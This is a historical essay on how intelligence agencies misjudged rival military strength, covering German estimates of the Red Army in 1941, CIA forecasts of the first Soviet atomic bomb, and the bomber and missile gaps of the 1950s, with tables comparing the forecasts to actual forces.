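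The German generals expected to win in eleven to fourteen weeks, according to Geoffrey Megargee's *Rejecting Catastrophe* (2019). They planned to destroy the Soviet armies west of the Dvina and Dnieper rivers, and thought the Soviet Union would have too few reserves to replace them. On 3 July, less than two weeks into the invasion, General Franz Halder, chief of the army general staff, wrote in his diary that the campaign was probably already won.

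On 11 August Halder wrote in his diary that "we have underestimated the Russian colossus". He noted that the Germans had expected about 200 enemy divisions and had already counted 360. Megargee warns that Halder edited the diary heavily after the war, but the figure of 200 agrees with the June estimate.

| | German assumption | Soviet strength |
|---|---|---|
| Soldiers, June 1941 | 2 million | Over 5 million |
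| Divisions, June 1941 | About 200 | About 300 |
| Divisions, August 1941 | 360 (Halder's count) | 401 |
| Tanks, June 1941 | About 10,000 | About 23,000, many of them obsolete or out of repair |
| Aircraft, June 1941 | 8,000 | Probably more than 15,000 |

The figure of about 300 follows from Megargee's numbers. The Soviet Union had 401 divisions on 1 August, after forming 144 new ones and losing 46, so it must have started with 303. German intelligence had therefore missed about a hundred existing divisions. Its larger mistake was to underestimate Soviet mobilisation. By 1 July the Soviet Union had called up another 5.3 million men, and it formed new divisions faster than the Germans could destroy the old ones. Many of the new divisions were badly armed and badly led, as Halder observed, but they kept the front from collapsing.

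Megargee notes that the Germans did overestimate one thing, the number of Soviet units in the western border districts, by 30 to 50 per cent. This made the problem worse, because the plan depended on catching most of the Red Army near the frontier, and much of it was further east.

German estimates of Soviet industry were also too low. In the spring of 1941 a few Luftwaffe experts visited six aircraft plants in the Urals and reported a large production programme, but their superiors ignored them, according to the Department of the Army. Halder's August entry, as Weapons and Warfare quotes it, extended his admission to the Soviet economy and transport. The Soviet Union moved more than 1,500 factories east in the second half of 1941 and built over 24,000 tanks and self-propelled guns in 1942, about four times as many as Germany.

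### Why German intelligence was so wrong

German officers, like some of their predecessors in 1914, thought Russia was weaker than its size suggested, but by 1941 racism had made this belief much stronger. Megargee describes generals who regarded the Soviet population as subhuman Slavs under Jewish leadership and expected the state to collapse after one heavy defeat. He sees no other explanation for why officers serving one totalitarian regime assumed another would be so fragile.

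Recent events seemed to support the Germans' low opinion of the Red Army. Stalin had dismissed, imprisoned or killed tens of thousands of officers in the purges of the late 1930s. In the winter of 1939–40 the Red Army performed badly against Finland, a country of fewer than four million people. The Germans paid less attention to the end of that war, when Soviet officers had learned from their mistakes and broken through the Finnish defences. Germany then defeated the French army, which the Germans had respected, in six weeks. This suggested that an enemy they considered weaker would fall even faster.

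Because of Soviet secrecy, the Germans had little evidence to contradict these beliefs. According to the Department of the Army, their only reliable source before the invasion was radio intercepts, which reached only as far as the Dnieper and Desna rivers. Soviet protests limited reconnaissance flights. A German handbook on the Soviet armed forces, quoted in Military History Visualized's *Operation Barbarossa*, described even the structure of the Soviet high command as uncertain and added, "Details are unknown". German planners took the lack of evidence about reserves in the interior to mean that there were few.

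Racism cannot be the whole explanation, because Germany's enemies made a similar mistake. On 23 June 1941 the American secretary of war, Henry Stimson, told President Roosevelt that his staff expected Germany to defeat the Soviet Union in one to three months. The purges, the Finnish war and Soviet secrecy had misled them too. Nazi ideology probably mattered more in how the Germans acted on their own estimate, since they prepared barely enough men and supplies for a short campaign and made no serious plan for a long one.

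A better estimate might not have prevented the invasion. By the end of July 1940, Hitler had told his staff that he wanted a war with the Soviet Union because he thought a conflict between Nazism and communism was inevitable. The tank general Heinz Guderian, however, wrote in his memoirs that Hitler said in August 1941 that he would not have started the war had he believed the Soviet tank figures in Guderian's 1937 book, though this account flatters Guderian.

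Halder's corrected count of 360 divisions had little effect. Colonel Walter Warlimont of the armed forces staff concluded on 6 August that the army would not reach its objectives that year, and on 1 September Hitler approved an assessment that allowed for this. But a large encirclement at Kiev in September revived the generals' optimism. They attacked towards Moscow in October, bringing up fuel and ammunition instead of winter clothing, and continued into December even though their infantry divisions had fallen to about 65 per cent of their strength.

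### The first Soviet atomic bomb

On 29 August 1949 the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan. The CIA had been forecasting the date since October 1946, when its Office of Reports and Estimates predicted that the Soviets would have a bomb between 1950 and 1953. In *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*, CIA historian Donald Steury (2005) shows that further analysis made the forecast more precise but less accurate. A July 1948 memorandum, reproduced by Atomic Archive as *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*, described mid-1950 as "remotely possible" and mid-1953 as the most probable date.

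The Joint Nuclear Energy Intelligence Committee's *Status of the U.S.S.R. Atomic Energy Project* (1949), dated 1 July, reached essentially the same conclusion. The committee included the CIA, the armed services, the State Department and the Atomic Energy Commission. William Burr (2009), who edits nuclear documents at the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, found that a CIA paper of 20 September, three weeks after the Soviet test, still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for the first Soviet bomb.

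The analysts had based their estimate on the pace of the American project. In June 1947 they judged that Soviet scientists had at most a small experimental reactor, the stage the United States had reached in December 1942, 31 months before it tested a bomb. Adding 31 months to June 1947 gives January 1950, which the analysts called "the absolute lower limit".

Steury concludes that American experience did not offer a valid timetable, but the American interval between first reactor and first bomb test was nearly right. The first Soviet reactor started on 25 December 1946, and the test came 32 months later. The analysts were off by about five months because they set the start too late, and by several more years because they thought a uranium shortage would slow the later work.

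The CIA based its uranium figures on prewar geological surveys, which showed little high-grade ore in the Soviet Union. But by 1946 Soviet miners were working usable deposits in the Urals, and Western analysts had no direct evidence of them. Soviet-controlled mines in Saxony and Czechoslovakia supplied more.

The CIA had one important clue. Late in 1946 a chemical engineer at a plant in Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that the plant was making very pure calcium, which can separate uranium metal from its ore. By January 1947 it was shipping 30 tons a month, while the United States made 3 to 5 tons a year. CIA tests confirmed that the calcium was suitable, and shipping papers traced some of it to a Soviet uranium works. The shipments implied production of up to 60 tons of uranium metal a month. At that rate, the Soviet Union would within four years have used up all the ore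 the CIA believed it had. The analysts concluded that the programme could not be so large, although another possible explanation was that the Soviet Union had more ore than they believed.

Steury suggests that many of the analysts had scientific backgrounds and were more comfortable with survey data than with an agent's reports. They also had other work, and none of the roughly 80 estimates the office wrote between 1946 and 1949 dealt solely with the Soviet atomic programme.

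In a covering note to the July 1949 estimate, R. Gordon Arneson, who handled atomic energy at the State Department, wrote that there was definite proof of a large Soviet programme to make heavy water. There were "not even low grade rumors" of reactor-grade graphite, though he did not rule it out. Either material can moderate the reaction in a reactor that makes plutonium. A programme using only heavy water could not have produced a bomb before mid-1951, but the plutonium for the first Soviet bomb came from a graphite reactor.

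Analysts also discounted espionage. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who had worked at Los Alamos, and other spies had given the Soviet Union details of the American plutonium bomb. Burr estimates that this saved a year or two, so espionage alone cannot explain the gap between 1949 and 1953. Analysts were also wrong about when the Soviet work began. Time's *Russian Manhattan Project* describes a study by the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the US Air Force, which found that Soviet scientists had started during the war, at about the same time as the Americans.

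According to Arneson, the estimate was already cautious, because military planners wanted to assume that the Soviet Union would solve its remaining problems quickly. Even so, the earliest date it allowed was about ten months too late, so even a worst-case estimate can underestimate a rival if analysts misjudge the worst case.

### Truman's response

The US Air Force detected the test partly through lucky timing, since its routine flights to collect radioactive dust had begun only that spring. On 3 September a weather aircraft flying from Japan to Alaska picked up radioactive traces, from which laboratories worked out that the bomb had used plutonium and exploded in late August. Truman announced the test on 23 September.

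In October the CIA's director, Roscoe Hillenkoetter, told Congress that the agency had been wrong by only a few months. He was counting from mid-1950, the earliest date the agency had thought possible for a Soviet bomb. Senators who counted from the date it had thought most probable put the error at almost four years, and one called it a "very bad mis-estimate".

The test also began a secret debate over whether to build a hydrogen bomb, a far more powerful weapon. The Atomic Energy Commission's scientific advisers, under J. Robert Oppenheimer, opposed building one that October. Commissioner Lewis Strauss and the Joint Chiefs of Staff were in favour. On 31 January 1950 Truman asked his advisers whether the Russians could build one. They said yes, and he told them to go ahead. Fuchs's arrest by British police two days later cannot have caused the decision, but it increased the pressure to work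 faster.

Truman also ordered a review of American strategy that day. The review led in April to NSC 68, which called for much higher military spending. By then the agencies had raised their forecasts. In July 1948 the CIA had expected the Soviet Union to have at most 50 bombs in 1955, and no more than 20 if it completed its first in 1953. An estimate of April 1950, published by the National Security Archive, put the Soviet stockpile at 100 bombs in 1953 and 200 between mid-1954 and the end of 1955. NSC 68 forecast 200 Soviet bombs by 1954 and for that reason treated it as a year of special danger.

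This correction seems sound, since later outside estimates also put the Soviet stockpile at about 200 in 1955. Air Force intelligence was less careful, reporting in October 1949 that Soviet bombers could already carry atomic bombs to the north-western United States and return. Burr notes that the Soviet Union had only a handful of deliverable weapons even at the end of 1951. The overestimates of Soviet bombers later in the 1950s were much larger.

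### Surprise or the bomb itself

Historians disagree about how much of this response came from surprise. Gregg Herken argues in *The Winning Weapon* (1980) that American leaders had built their policy on the belief that their monopoly would last, so its early end shocked them. Melvyn Leffler gives surprise less weight, presenting NSC 68 in *A Preponderance of Power* (1992) as a demand for more money and forces to pursue aims the administration already had. Burr calls the end of the monopoly one of several stimuli for NSC 68. The communist victory in China, also in 1949, was another.

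Everyone had expected a Soviet bomb eventually, as American Heritage's *1949 Fifty Years Ago* points out, but the timing was worrying. An early bomb would have been dangerous even if it had been predicted. In January 1950 Truman asked about what the Soviet Union could do next, and he would have had the same reason to ask if the CIA had correctly predicted August 1949. A correct forecast might even have led to an earlier build-up, in which case the error delayed the American response and then made it more abrupt.

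Surprise probably mattered more for the hydrogen bomb. The CIA had expected the first Soviet atomic test years too late, so Oppenheimer's side could hardly reassure Truman with an estimate that the Soviet Union was far from a hydrogen bomb. If the test had come in 1953, the argument over the hydrogen bomb would probably have come later too. But some of the expansion was already under way. Truman had set up a committee to consider producing more atomic bombs in July 1949, a month before the test.

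The Soviet bomb and the surprise it caused were not enough to get NSC 68 funded. Truman kept the defence budget at around $13 billion through the spring of 1950 and approved the paper's conclusions only in September, three months after North Korea invaded the South. Congress then more than tripled military spending. The bomb may also have contributed to the war. Burr cites evidence that it made Stalin more confident when he approved the North Korean plan, an effect that did not depend on whether Washington had predicted the bomb.

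## The bomber gap, 1955–1958

In the early 1950s Soviet bombers could reach most American cities only on one-way flights. Two new aircraft that appeared over Moscow in 1954 and 1955 seemed able to bomb the United States and return. By January 1957 American intelligence agencies expected the Soviet Union to have 800 of them in service by mid-1960. Politicians and journalists feared a Soviet lead, which they called a "bomber gap". The Soviet Union never had more than about 200 of these bombers.

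### The 1955 air display

The first of the two aircraft was the M-4, a four-engined jet that NATO called the Bison and Americans compared with their new B-52. A single Bison had appeared at the 1954 May Day parade. According to the CIA's *The Riddle Inside the Enigma*, a history of the estimates, ten Bisons flew around the reviewing stand in changing formations at the 1955 Aviation Day display, and observers thought they had seen at least 20. Analysts made the usual allowance for aircraft left on the ground and concluded that the Soviet Union might have 40. The ten were probably all the Bisons it had built, so the estimate was up to four times too high before anyone made a forecast.

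Accounts of the display differ. Michael Krepon writes in *The Bomber Gap* (Arms Control Wonk, 2012) that the same ten Bisons and Bears passed the stand six times, which would have looked like 60 aircraft. The CIA's version better fits the agencies' estimate the following January that the Soviet Union had about 40 Bisons.

The second new aircraft was the Tu-95, or Bear, a heavy bomber with turboprop engines. The first three Bears appeared at the Tushino air show in July 1955, and this bomber also seemed to be in series production.

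The trick with the formations had a limited effect on the count. The CIA's *Soviet Capabilities for Deception* (1957) records that observers saw 22 Bisons and 12 Bears in the air together on 26 April 1956, so the Soviet Union was building both aircraft. The January figure for Bisons was perhaps twice the true one, and the forecasts were much less accurate.

### From 40 bombers to 800

Before the display, American analysts had expected the Soviet Union to develop heavy bombers in the same order as the United States, which had gone from the B-29 to the much larger B-36 and then to the B-52. The Soviet Union had copied the B-29 as the Tu-4, so analysts expected an equivalent of the B-36 next and mass production of a jet like the B-52 by the end of the decade. In 1954 they forecast that the Soviets would have about 100 jet heavy bombers by mid-1959.

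The Bison arrived without the intermediate aircraft. Analysts took this as evidence of a crash programme and raised their estimates of Soviet production, though they might have concluded that Soviet designers were not following the American sequence. They gave less weight to the history of the Soviet air force, which had traditionally supported the army and after the war had seemed more interested in aircraft for Europe and Asia than in intercontinental bombers.

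The agencies explained their method in NIE 11-56, *Soviet Gross Capabilities for Attack on the US and Key Overseas Installations* (CIA, March 1956). They admitted that they lacked the evidence to estimate the planned size of the Soviet long-range force with confidence. They saw no sign that the number of bomber units would fall, so they assumed that the force would keep its current strength and replace its 760 old Tu-4s with newer types. They also assumed that Soviet leaders would see the ability to attack American nuclear forces as essential, and would have to rely mainly on bombers until missiles were ready.

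From this they concluded that the Soviet Union would build about 700 Bisons and 460 Bears by mid-1959, and have 400 Bisons and 300 Bears in operational units. Building 700 Bisons in that time would have required a rate of about 15 a month. According to the agencies' later figures, the Soviet Union built about two Bisons a month between July 1956 and mid-1957.

The table gives the successive forecasts. The last two rows of estimates come from a comparison in *Memorandum From John Eisenhower to Goodpaster*, written by the president's son, a White House aide.

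| Estimate | Heavy bombers forecast for mid-1959 | Heavy bombers forecast for mid-1960 |
|---|---|---|
| NIE 11-5-54 (1954) | About 100, jets only | – |
| NIE 11-56 (March 1956) | 700 (400 Bisons, 300 Bears) | – |
| SNIE 11-6-57 (January 1957) | – | 800 (500 Bisons, 300 Bears) |
| NIE 11-4-57 (November 1957) | 250–450, including tankers | 400–600, including tankers |
| NIE 11-4-58 (1958) | 100–150, including tankers | 100–200, including tankers |
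| Actual | Fewer than 100 Bisons ever built; a Bear force of about 100 | |

The totals in the last row come from the CIA's history, though other published counts of Bison production run as high as 125. The 1954 forecast was close to the actual total, but the 1956 forecast was off by a factor of about four, even though the agencies by then had better evidence that the aircraft existed.

In the March 1956 estimate, the agencies described their figures as forces that the Soviet Union "could acquire" and was likely to acquire, but said they could not be confident that it would have them. They thus offered the same number as both a worst-case estimate and a prediction. They also noted that Soviet leaders might concentrate on missiles. By the late 1950s at the latest, the Soviet Union had chosen intercontinental missiles over a large bomber force, and it apparently never considered the Bison a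 satisfactory aircraft.

### The Air Force and its rivals

The US Air Force was asking for more B-52s, so it had an obvious interest in high estimates of the Soviet bomber fleet. In 1956 it claimed that the Soviet Union already had almost 100 Bisons, more than twice the agencies' figure. But the intelligence chiefs of the Army, the Navy and the State Department all concurred in the March 1956 estimate, so the Air Force did not impose the forecast on everyone else.

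Agreement soon became harder to reach. The next major estimate took from 7 May to 2 August 1956 to settle, and the CIA's *Post-Mortem on NIE 11-4-56* (1956) lists current Soviet heavy bomber strength among the issues that caused the most delay. In January 1957 the Army's intelligence chief refused to accept the forecast of 800.

By November the services were disagreeing in the footnotes of NIE 11-4-57, reproduced in the State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate*. The main text estimated that the Soviet Union would have 400 to 600 heavy bombers and tankers in mid-1960. The Air Force believed that all of these would be bombers and that there would be another 300 to 350 tankers. The Army and the Joint Staff replied that the expected production programme had not appeared, and that even the low figures required an increase no one had observed.

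The Army turned out to be right, but it was not neutral, since it competed with the Air Force for money. In its dissent, the Army compared the forecast with what Soviet factories had done since the previous one, whereas the Air Force based its footnote on what it thought the Soviet Union would consider essential for a general war.

### What the U-2 photographed

In the summer of 1956 the CIA began flying the U-2, a high-altitude reconnaissance aircraft, over the Soviet Union. Its first route there went to the naval shipyards at Leningrad. According to *Metz, France*, a museum's account of the flights, the route also crossed several major airfields so that analysts could count Bison bombers.

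*The End of the Bomber Gap*, a passage reprinted from the CIA's official history (Pedlow and Welzenbach, 1992, *The Central Intelligence Agency and Overhead Reconnaissance*), reports eight flights beyond the Iron Curtain between 20 June and 10 July, five of them over the Soviet Union. Photographs of nine long-range bomber bases showed no Bisons at any of them. Allen Dulles, the director of the CIA, later called this "million-dollar" photography.

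The agencies had already forecast 700 heavy bombers in March, more than three months before the first flight, so the high forecasts cannot have come from the flights' photographs. A popular account nevertheless says that the pilot Martin Knutson photographed 30 Bisons at a single airfield on 9 July, and that analysts produced the forecasts by multiplying them by the number of Soviet bomber bases. Thirty aircraft at each of nine bases would have made 270, but the agencies' August estimate put total Bison production up to 1 July at about 40. The agencies later wrote that their latest evidence had made them reduce their previous figures. The CIA's 1958 papers on Bison production also count against the popular account, because the agency was by then relying on evidence from the factory and found that output had slowed.

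Knutson may still have photographed 30 Bisons, which would have been most of those in existence. He remembered the airfield as Engels, a bomber base on the Volga, but his route passed near Leningrad, so he probably had the name wrong. If he flew over a field that received new aircraft from the factory rather than one of the nine operational bases, both accounts of what the cameras recorded could be right.

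The Cold War Museum's *The Impact of U.S. Aerial Reconnaissance during the Early Cold War (1947-1962)* points out that empty bases alone could not show whether the Soviet Union was producing Bisons.

### Why the forecast outlasted the photographs

The photographs settled the number of Bisons in 1956, but six months later the agencies raised their forecast to 800. Pedlow and Welzenbach's statement that the photographs ended the controversy over Soviet bomber strength is therefore true only of the 1956 count. The forecast had never depended much on the current count. In the May 1957 paper on deception, the agencies judged that an error in the present figure would only slightly affect the 1960 figure, which rested mostly on "deduction and argument".

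The same paper considered whether the Soviet Union might be running a small bomber programme as a hoax, to make Americans expect a large one. The agencies thought this unlikely. They reasoned that the Soviet Union needed a powerful intercontinental force, would have to rely on bombers for some years, and would therefore build them. The forecast itself rested on these assumptions, so they could hardly serve as a check on it. The agencies conceded that they might be deceiving themselves.

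Procedure also slowed the correction. On 16 May 1957 the Board of National Estimates reviewed the evidence in the CIA's *Desirability of Interim Revision of Estimate on Soviet Heavy Bomber Strength* (1957). It found 35 to 45 Bisons and 30 to 40 Bears in operational units, while the August 1956 estimate had predicted about 90 and 130 by mid-1957. The board agreed that this cast doubt on the forecast of 800. But it advised against an immediate revision, because a few more months of evidence would give a better answer and because it did not want to revise the bomber figures separately from those for submarines and missiles. The forecast therefore stood until November.

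Even then the agencies allowed for the possibility that a second factory was making Bisons. They had unusually good evidence on the one known Bison plant, which had built 65 by mid-1957. But some other evidence suggested that as many as 90 might be in service, which would have required a plant nobody had found. In April 1958 Sherman Kent reported that the bomber programme seemed to be winding down. The following month the Air Force suggested photographing sites at Kuybyshev, Kazan and Irkutsk, where it suspected further production. A British pilot flew a U-2 over the Kuybyshev factory in December 1959 and found no sign of the extra bombers. By then the agencies had concluded, in NIE 11-4-58, that Soviet leaders had probably decided against a rapid build-up.

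### Secrecy and the dispute in Congress

The public argument continued because the government could not reveal its U-2 photographs. In November 1956 the CIA began giving Congress lower figures for Bison production without naming the source. Some members suspected that the earlier figures had been inflated to win money for the Air Force. Others wondered whether the White House had ordered the lower ones to hold down military spending.

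The change in the estimates remained a delicate matter with Congress. When CIA officials circulated their memorandum *Downward Revision of Estimates on Soviet BISON Strength* in March 1957, they sent a copy to the agency's legislative counsel.

Secrecy also kept the photographs from many of the CIA's own analysts. The Office of Security attached clearances to particular posts, locked the pictures in a special room and kept U-2 information out of CIA publications. Pedlow and Welzenbach believe this material would have greatly helped the analysts who were denied it. The restrictions may be one reason the forecast changed so slowly, though the board's memorandum of May 1957 shows that the senior estimators already knew production was low.

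### The effect on American bombers

The most public use of the estimates came before any of these corrections. In 1956 Stuart Symington, a Democratic senator who had been the first secretary of the Air Force and hoped to become president, held three months of hearings on air power. According to Arms Control Wonk, the hearings found that the Soviet Union already had more B-52-class bombers than the United States, and would gain strategic superiority in the air between 1958 and 1960 unless the Air Force got more money. General Curtis LeMay, head of the Strategic Air Command, testified that the Soviet Union would be stronger from 1958 on and might therefore feel it should attack.

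The claim about existing bombers may have been true in a narrow sense, since the first B-52s reached LeMay's squadrons only in June 1955. But it left out about 300 B-36s and more than 1,000 medium-range B-47s, which could fly from overseas bases or refuel in the air.

President Eisenhower thought the danger was exaggerated and wanted to limit the budget deficit, but in the spring of 1956 he still asked for money to speed up B-52 production. Congress went further that summer and added about $900 million to the Air Force's budget. Analysts had not yet finished studying the first U-2 photographs, so the better estimate came too late to influence the vote. Once Eisenhower had the photographs, he could refuse Air Force requests for still more B-52s to "catch up" with the Soviet Union, according to Pedlow and Welzenbach.

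The error led to far fewer bombers than the whole American force of more than 2,000 B-47s and nearly 750 B-52s, which some accounts attribute to it. Congress had paid for most of the B-47s during the Korean War, and they were entering service in large numbers before the Bison first appeared in public. The B-52 had flown in 1952 and was in production by the time of the 1955 display. The Air Force had wanted more bombers long before it could cite a Soviet fleet as a reason. In January 1948 a presidential commission on air policy called for 120 more bombers than President Truman thought advisable.

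The $900 million that Congress added in 1956 gives a rough upper limit for what the hearings achieved. At $6 million to $8 million each, it would have bought 110 to 150 B-52s, at most a fifth of the total. The hearings' effect may have been smaller, because the Air Force did not have to spend all the money on B-52s and Congress might have voted some of it anyway in an election year. But the scare probably also made it easier to win approval for bombers the administration had already planned, which the added money does not reflect.

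By the end of 1959 the Strategic Air Command had nearly 500 B-52s, more than the 400 Bisons the agencies had once expected the Soviet Union to have that year. Boeing kept building B-52s until 1962, four years after the agencies dropped their forecast of a large Soviet bomber force.

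## The missile gap, 1957–1961

While American agencies were lowering their bomber forecasts, the Soviet Union began testing a weapon that no defence could stop. On 26 August 1957 it announced that it had fired an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a rocket that could carry a nuclear warhead to another continent. On 4 October it used the same kind of rocket to launch Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. American politicians and journalists came to fear a large Soviet lead in ICBMs, which they called the "missile gap". In February 1960 the agencies forecast that the Soviet Union would have 140 to 200 ICBM launchers by mid-1961, but it had only four by then.

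In *Interview with Howard Stoertz* (War and Peace in the Nuclear Age, 1986), Stoertz, who worked for the CIA's Board of National Estimates, recalled that he and his colleagues had expected a Soviet satellite at about that time. The burst of missile tests that came with it impressed them more. The Americans had mostly kept their satellite and missile programmes apart, while the Soviet Union was using one rocket for both and seemed to be advancing quickly.

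In December 1957 the agencies judged that the Soviet ICBM had an extremely high priority and might already be a "crash" programme. According to the CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970), they thought the Soviet Union could have its first operational missiles between mid-1958 and mid-1959, and 500 of them between mid-1960 and mid-1961.

Nikita Khrushchev encouraged this belief. In February 1959 he announced that the Soviet Union had organised the mass production of ICBMs. Parkinson and Potter report in *Closing the Missile Gap*, a CIA in-house history, that the agency's missile analysts accepted the claim as fact in a paper that June, although they had seen little new evidence of deployment.

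### The forecasts and the actual force

The agencies issued their most important forecast, NIE 11-8-59, in February 1960. For the first time they counted launchers instead of missiles, because a missile in storage is not an immediate threat. Parkinson and Potter compared the forecast with the number of launchers that analysts later established.

| Date | Actual launchers | Agencies' forecast | Air Force forecast |
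|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| Mid-1961 | 4 | 140–200 | 185 |
| Mid-1962 | 38 | 250–350 | 385 |
| Mid-1963 | 91 | 350–450 | 640 |

The main forecast was 35 to 50 times too high for mid-1961 and four to five times too high for mid-1963, when the error was smaller because the Soviet Union was deploying a newer missile. The Air Force formally dissented only about the later years, and its figure for 1961 was within the range the other agencies accepted. The Air Force believed that Soviet leaders wanted decisive superiority over the United States, while the main text said they wanted enough missiles to deter an attack or to strike first if war seemed certain.

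### Assumed factories and assumed targets

The low end of the February 1960 forecast was based on the assumed output of one missile factory, and the high end on that of two. The CIA's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), the joint estimate of June 1961, gives an example of the arithmetic, in which the agencies assumed that one large factory had started production in early 1959 and reached a peak of 10 to 15 missiles a month by mid-1960.

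If output rose steadily over those 18 months, the factory would have made about 90 to 135 missiles by mid-1960. Another year at the peak rate would have added 120 to 180, for a total of about 210 to 315, close to the agencies' own figure of 200 to 300 by mid-1961. The agencies then set aside missiles for tests and space launches, which left 125 to 200 for the armed forces. They thought it reasonable to assume three missiles for every two launchers.

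The arithmetic was correct, but nobody had found the factory. The agencies thought it was probably in the city of Kuybyshev and had narrowed the search to a few large plants. In the CIA's August 1960 estimate, *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965*, the Army's intelligence chief objected that there was no evidence the Soviet Union had made more ICBMs than it needed for testing.

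The agencies believed that Soviet industry could produce far more missiles than they were forecasting, so they could not determine the size of the force from assumptions about output. They therefore also considered how many missiles the Soviet Union would want. They calculated that about 50 launchers could hit the 25 largest American metropolitan areas, and that about 100 could severely damage the bomber bases of the Strategic Air Command. They had to use American standards for how much damage a Soviet planner would demand. In late 1960, Khrushchev had told officials from allied countries that 300 missiles were enough to "destroy" the United States. From this the agencies concluded that he was building several hundred launchers.

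In a chapter reprinted in Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, the journalist Fred Kaplan traces the missile forecast directly to the failed bomber forecast. He argues that Air Force intelligence had calculated that a Soviet attack would need about 500 bombers, and that when the bombers did not appear, it applied the same number to missiles. Stoertz gave a less damaging explanation, saying that the agencies chose round numbers such as 100 and 500 arbitrarily and then asked how soon the Soviet Union could reach them. On either account, the number did not come from evidence of Soviet production.

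### How analysts misread the SS-6 tests

The missile the Soviet Union tested in 1957, which Americans called the SS-6, was a good rocket but a poor weapon. It weighed about 500,000 pounds and was about twice as bulky as the American Atlas. Its crews could not keep it fuelled for long because its liquid propellants had to stay very cold. A launch site needed rail lines, storage for at least five large tank cars of propellant per missile, and buildings for assembly and checking.

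American analysts knew most of this. But the Soviet Union kept testing the SS-6, and until late 1960 the analysts saw no sign of a replacement. They reasoned that a government would not spend years perfecting a missile it did not intend to deploy. In August 1959 Allen Dulles, the director of the CIA, convened the Hyland panel, a group of missile engineers and officers who advised him on the Soviet programme. The panel's members did not doubt that the Soviet Union would deploy the SS-6.

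Soviet leaders had apparently decided in about 1958 to deploy only a few SS-6 missiles and to develop a smaller one, the SS-7, whose fuel could be stored. The SS-6 remained useful for launching spacecraft, and its tests also served that purpose. The panel had asked whether some of the supposed missile tests were really for the space programme, but nobody could settle the question.

Some preparations for the new missile looked like preparations to deploy the old one, the SS-6. In the second half of 1959 the Soviet Union began building a pair of simpler launch pads at Tyuratam, its ICBM test range in Kazakhstan. As late as June 1961, the main interpretations in the joint estimate treated these pads as a probable model for operational SS-6 sites. According to Parkinson and Potter, analysts with better photographs might have linked the pads to a second-generation missile.

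The firing record was ambiguous in the same way. Until mid-1960, about 80 per cent of the missiles worked once they were in flight. In the first four months of 1961, the Soviet Union fired ten, more than in all of 1960, and only six reached the target area in Kamchatka. The agencies wondered whether the Soviet Union had redesigned parts of the SS-6 or was training new crews, and mentioned a new missile only as a possibility. Later analysis showed that the Soviet Union had begun testing two new missiles, the SS-7 and the SS-8.

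### Signs of a smaller programme

The Soviet Union's infrequent ICBM tests were the first strong evidence against a crash programme. It had carried out ten by November 1958, and the Hyland panel expected another 20 to 30 by July 1959. When the panel met again that August, there had been only 15 more. It concluded that the programme was moving at a "deliberate" pace, but still thought the Soviet Union could have as many as 400 to 500 operational missiles by late 1962.

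Thomas Lanphier, an executive at Convair, which made the Atlas missile, had noticed a similar inconsistency a year earlier and drawn the opposite conclusion. In August 1958 he and Senator Stuart Symington, whose aide he had once been, went to see Dulles, who told them that the Soviet Union had tested only six ICBMs. In Convair's experience a missile needed at least 20 tests before it was ready, so Lanphier could not see how the Soviet Union would have 100 in service by 1959 or 1960, as forecast. He was right that both figures could not be correct, but he concluded that the CIA was missing tests, when in fact the forecast was too high. A committee under an Air Force colonel looked for the missing tests and found none. It suspected that Lanphier's sources had included tests of shorter-range missiles.

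The search for launch sites also produced little. By April 1960 a working group of the intelligence agencies had reviewed about 95 places where the Soviet Union might be deploying ICBMs. It confirmed one, the test range at Tyuratam. It classed none as probable, four as possible and twelve as undetermined, and considered the rest doubtful or ruled them out. The Air Force had kept its own long list of suspected sites, and the committee's chairman, himself an Air Force officer, had to demand it in writing.

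Roland Inlow, who led the CIA's analysis of missile production, and his colleagues learned from American contractors how many people and factories the United States needed to build its own missile bases. From this, Inlow estimated that a Soviet force of the forecast size would take hundreds of thousands of construction workers, perhaps as many as 500,000, along with numerous factories. No trace of such a workforce had reached the West from any source, and gaps in photographic coverage could not explain this as easily as they could explain the failure to see a particular base.

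Inlow's figure relied on an American analogy, and the Soviet Union might have needed fewer workers for simpler bases. But even a tenth of that workforce would have been hard to hide completely.

### Proving a negative

The agencies still forecast a large force because they did not know how much weight to give to finding nothing. In February 1961 Sherman Kent drafted a note, included in the CIA's papers on the gap, for Dulles to use with Congress. Kent was confident about the missile's range and design because American stations monitored nearly every successful test, but the evidence on production and deployment was "fragmentary and equivocal". He would have preferred to give no numbers, but he thought the threat was too serious to leave them out.

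How much an empty search proves depends on how much of the ground it covers. Suppose the Soviet Union had ten launch complexes, placed at random in the regions that suited them, and analysts could recognise any complex they photographed. If their cameras had covered a share c of those regions, the chance of missing all ten would be:

(1 − c)^10

If the forecast were right, searching photographs of a tenth of the area would still leave about a 35 per cent chance of finding nothing, so finding nothing would be only weak evidence against it. With half the area photographed, that chance would fall to about 0.1 per cent. The U-2 could photograph a chosen site in detail but could not search a country the size of the Soviet Union. President Eisenhower had also suspended flights over the country for 16 months because he feared the diplomatic consequences.

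The agencies disagreed about this problem. Army intelligence argued in August 1960 that much of the evidence consisted of "negative indications", and that dismissing it as insufficient led to overestimates. The Air Force replied that Soviet secrecy and poor coverage would hide most of a real programme. Its analysts interpreted long pauses in testing as a sign that the Soviet Union was preparing to deploy. According to Kaplan, some Strategic Air Command officers even told audiences that the missiles were hidden in barn silos and medieval monasteries, a claim that photographs could not disprove.

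As in the bomber dispute, each service's position suited its budget. The Air Force was asking for several thousand ICBMs of its own. Stoertz knew some of the officers and thought most of them were sincere. Air Force officers believed that any great power would want a large intercontinental force, so it took a lot of evidence to persuade them that the Soviet Union had not built one.

The Army and Navy were closest to the truth, as the Army had been about bombers. But few people took their low figures seriously, partly because both services had an obvious interest in the budget. The Navy also had a poor reputation on Soviet technology, because its intelligence chief had refused for years to believe that the Soviet Union had exploded an atomic bomb.

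The August 1960 estimate contained 36 dissenting footnotes. The agencies could not agree on a single forecast, so they described three possible Soviet programmes and let each agency choose. The table shows how their forecasts for mid-1963 changed.

| Estimate | CIA director or main text | Air Force | Army and Navy |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 1960 | 350–450 | 640 | Low end of the range |
| August 1960 | 400 | 700 | 200 |
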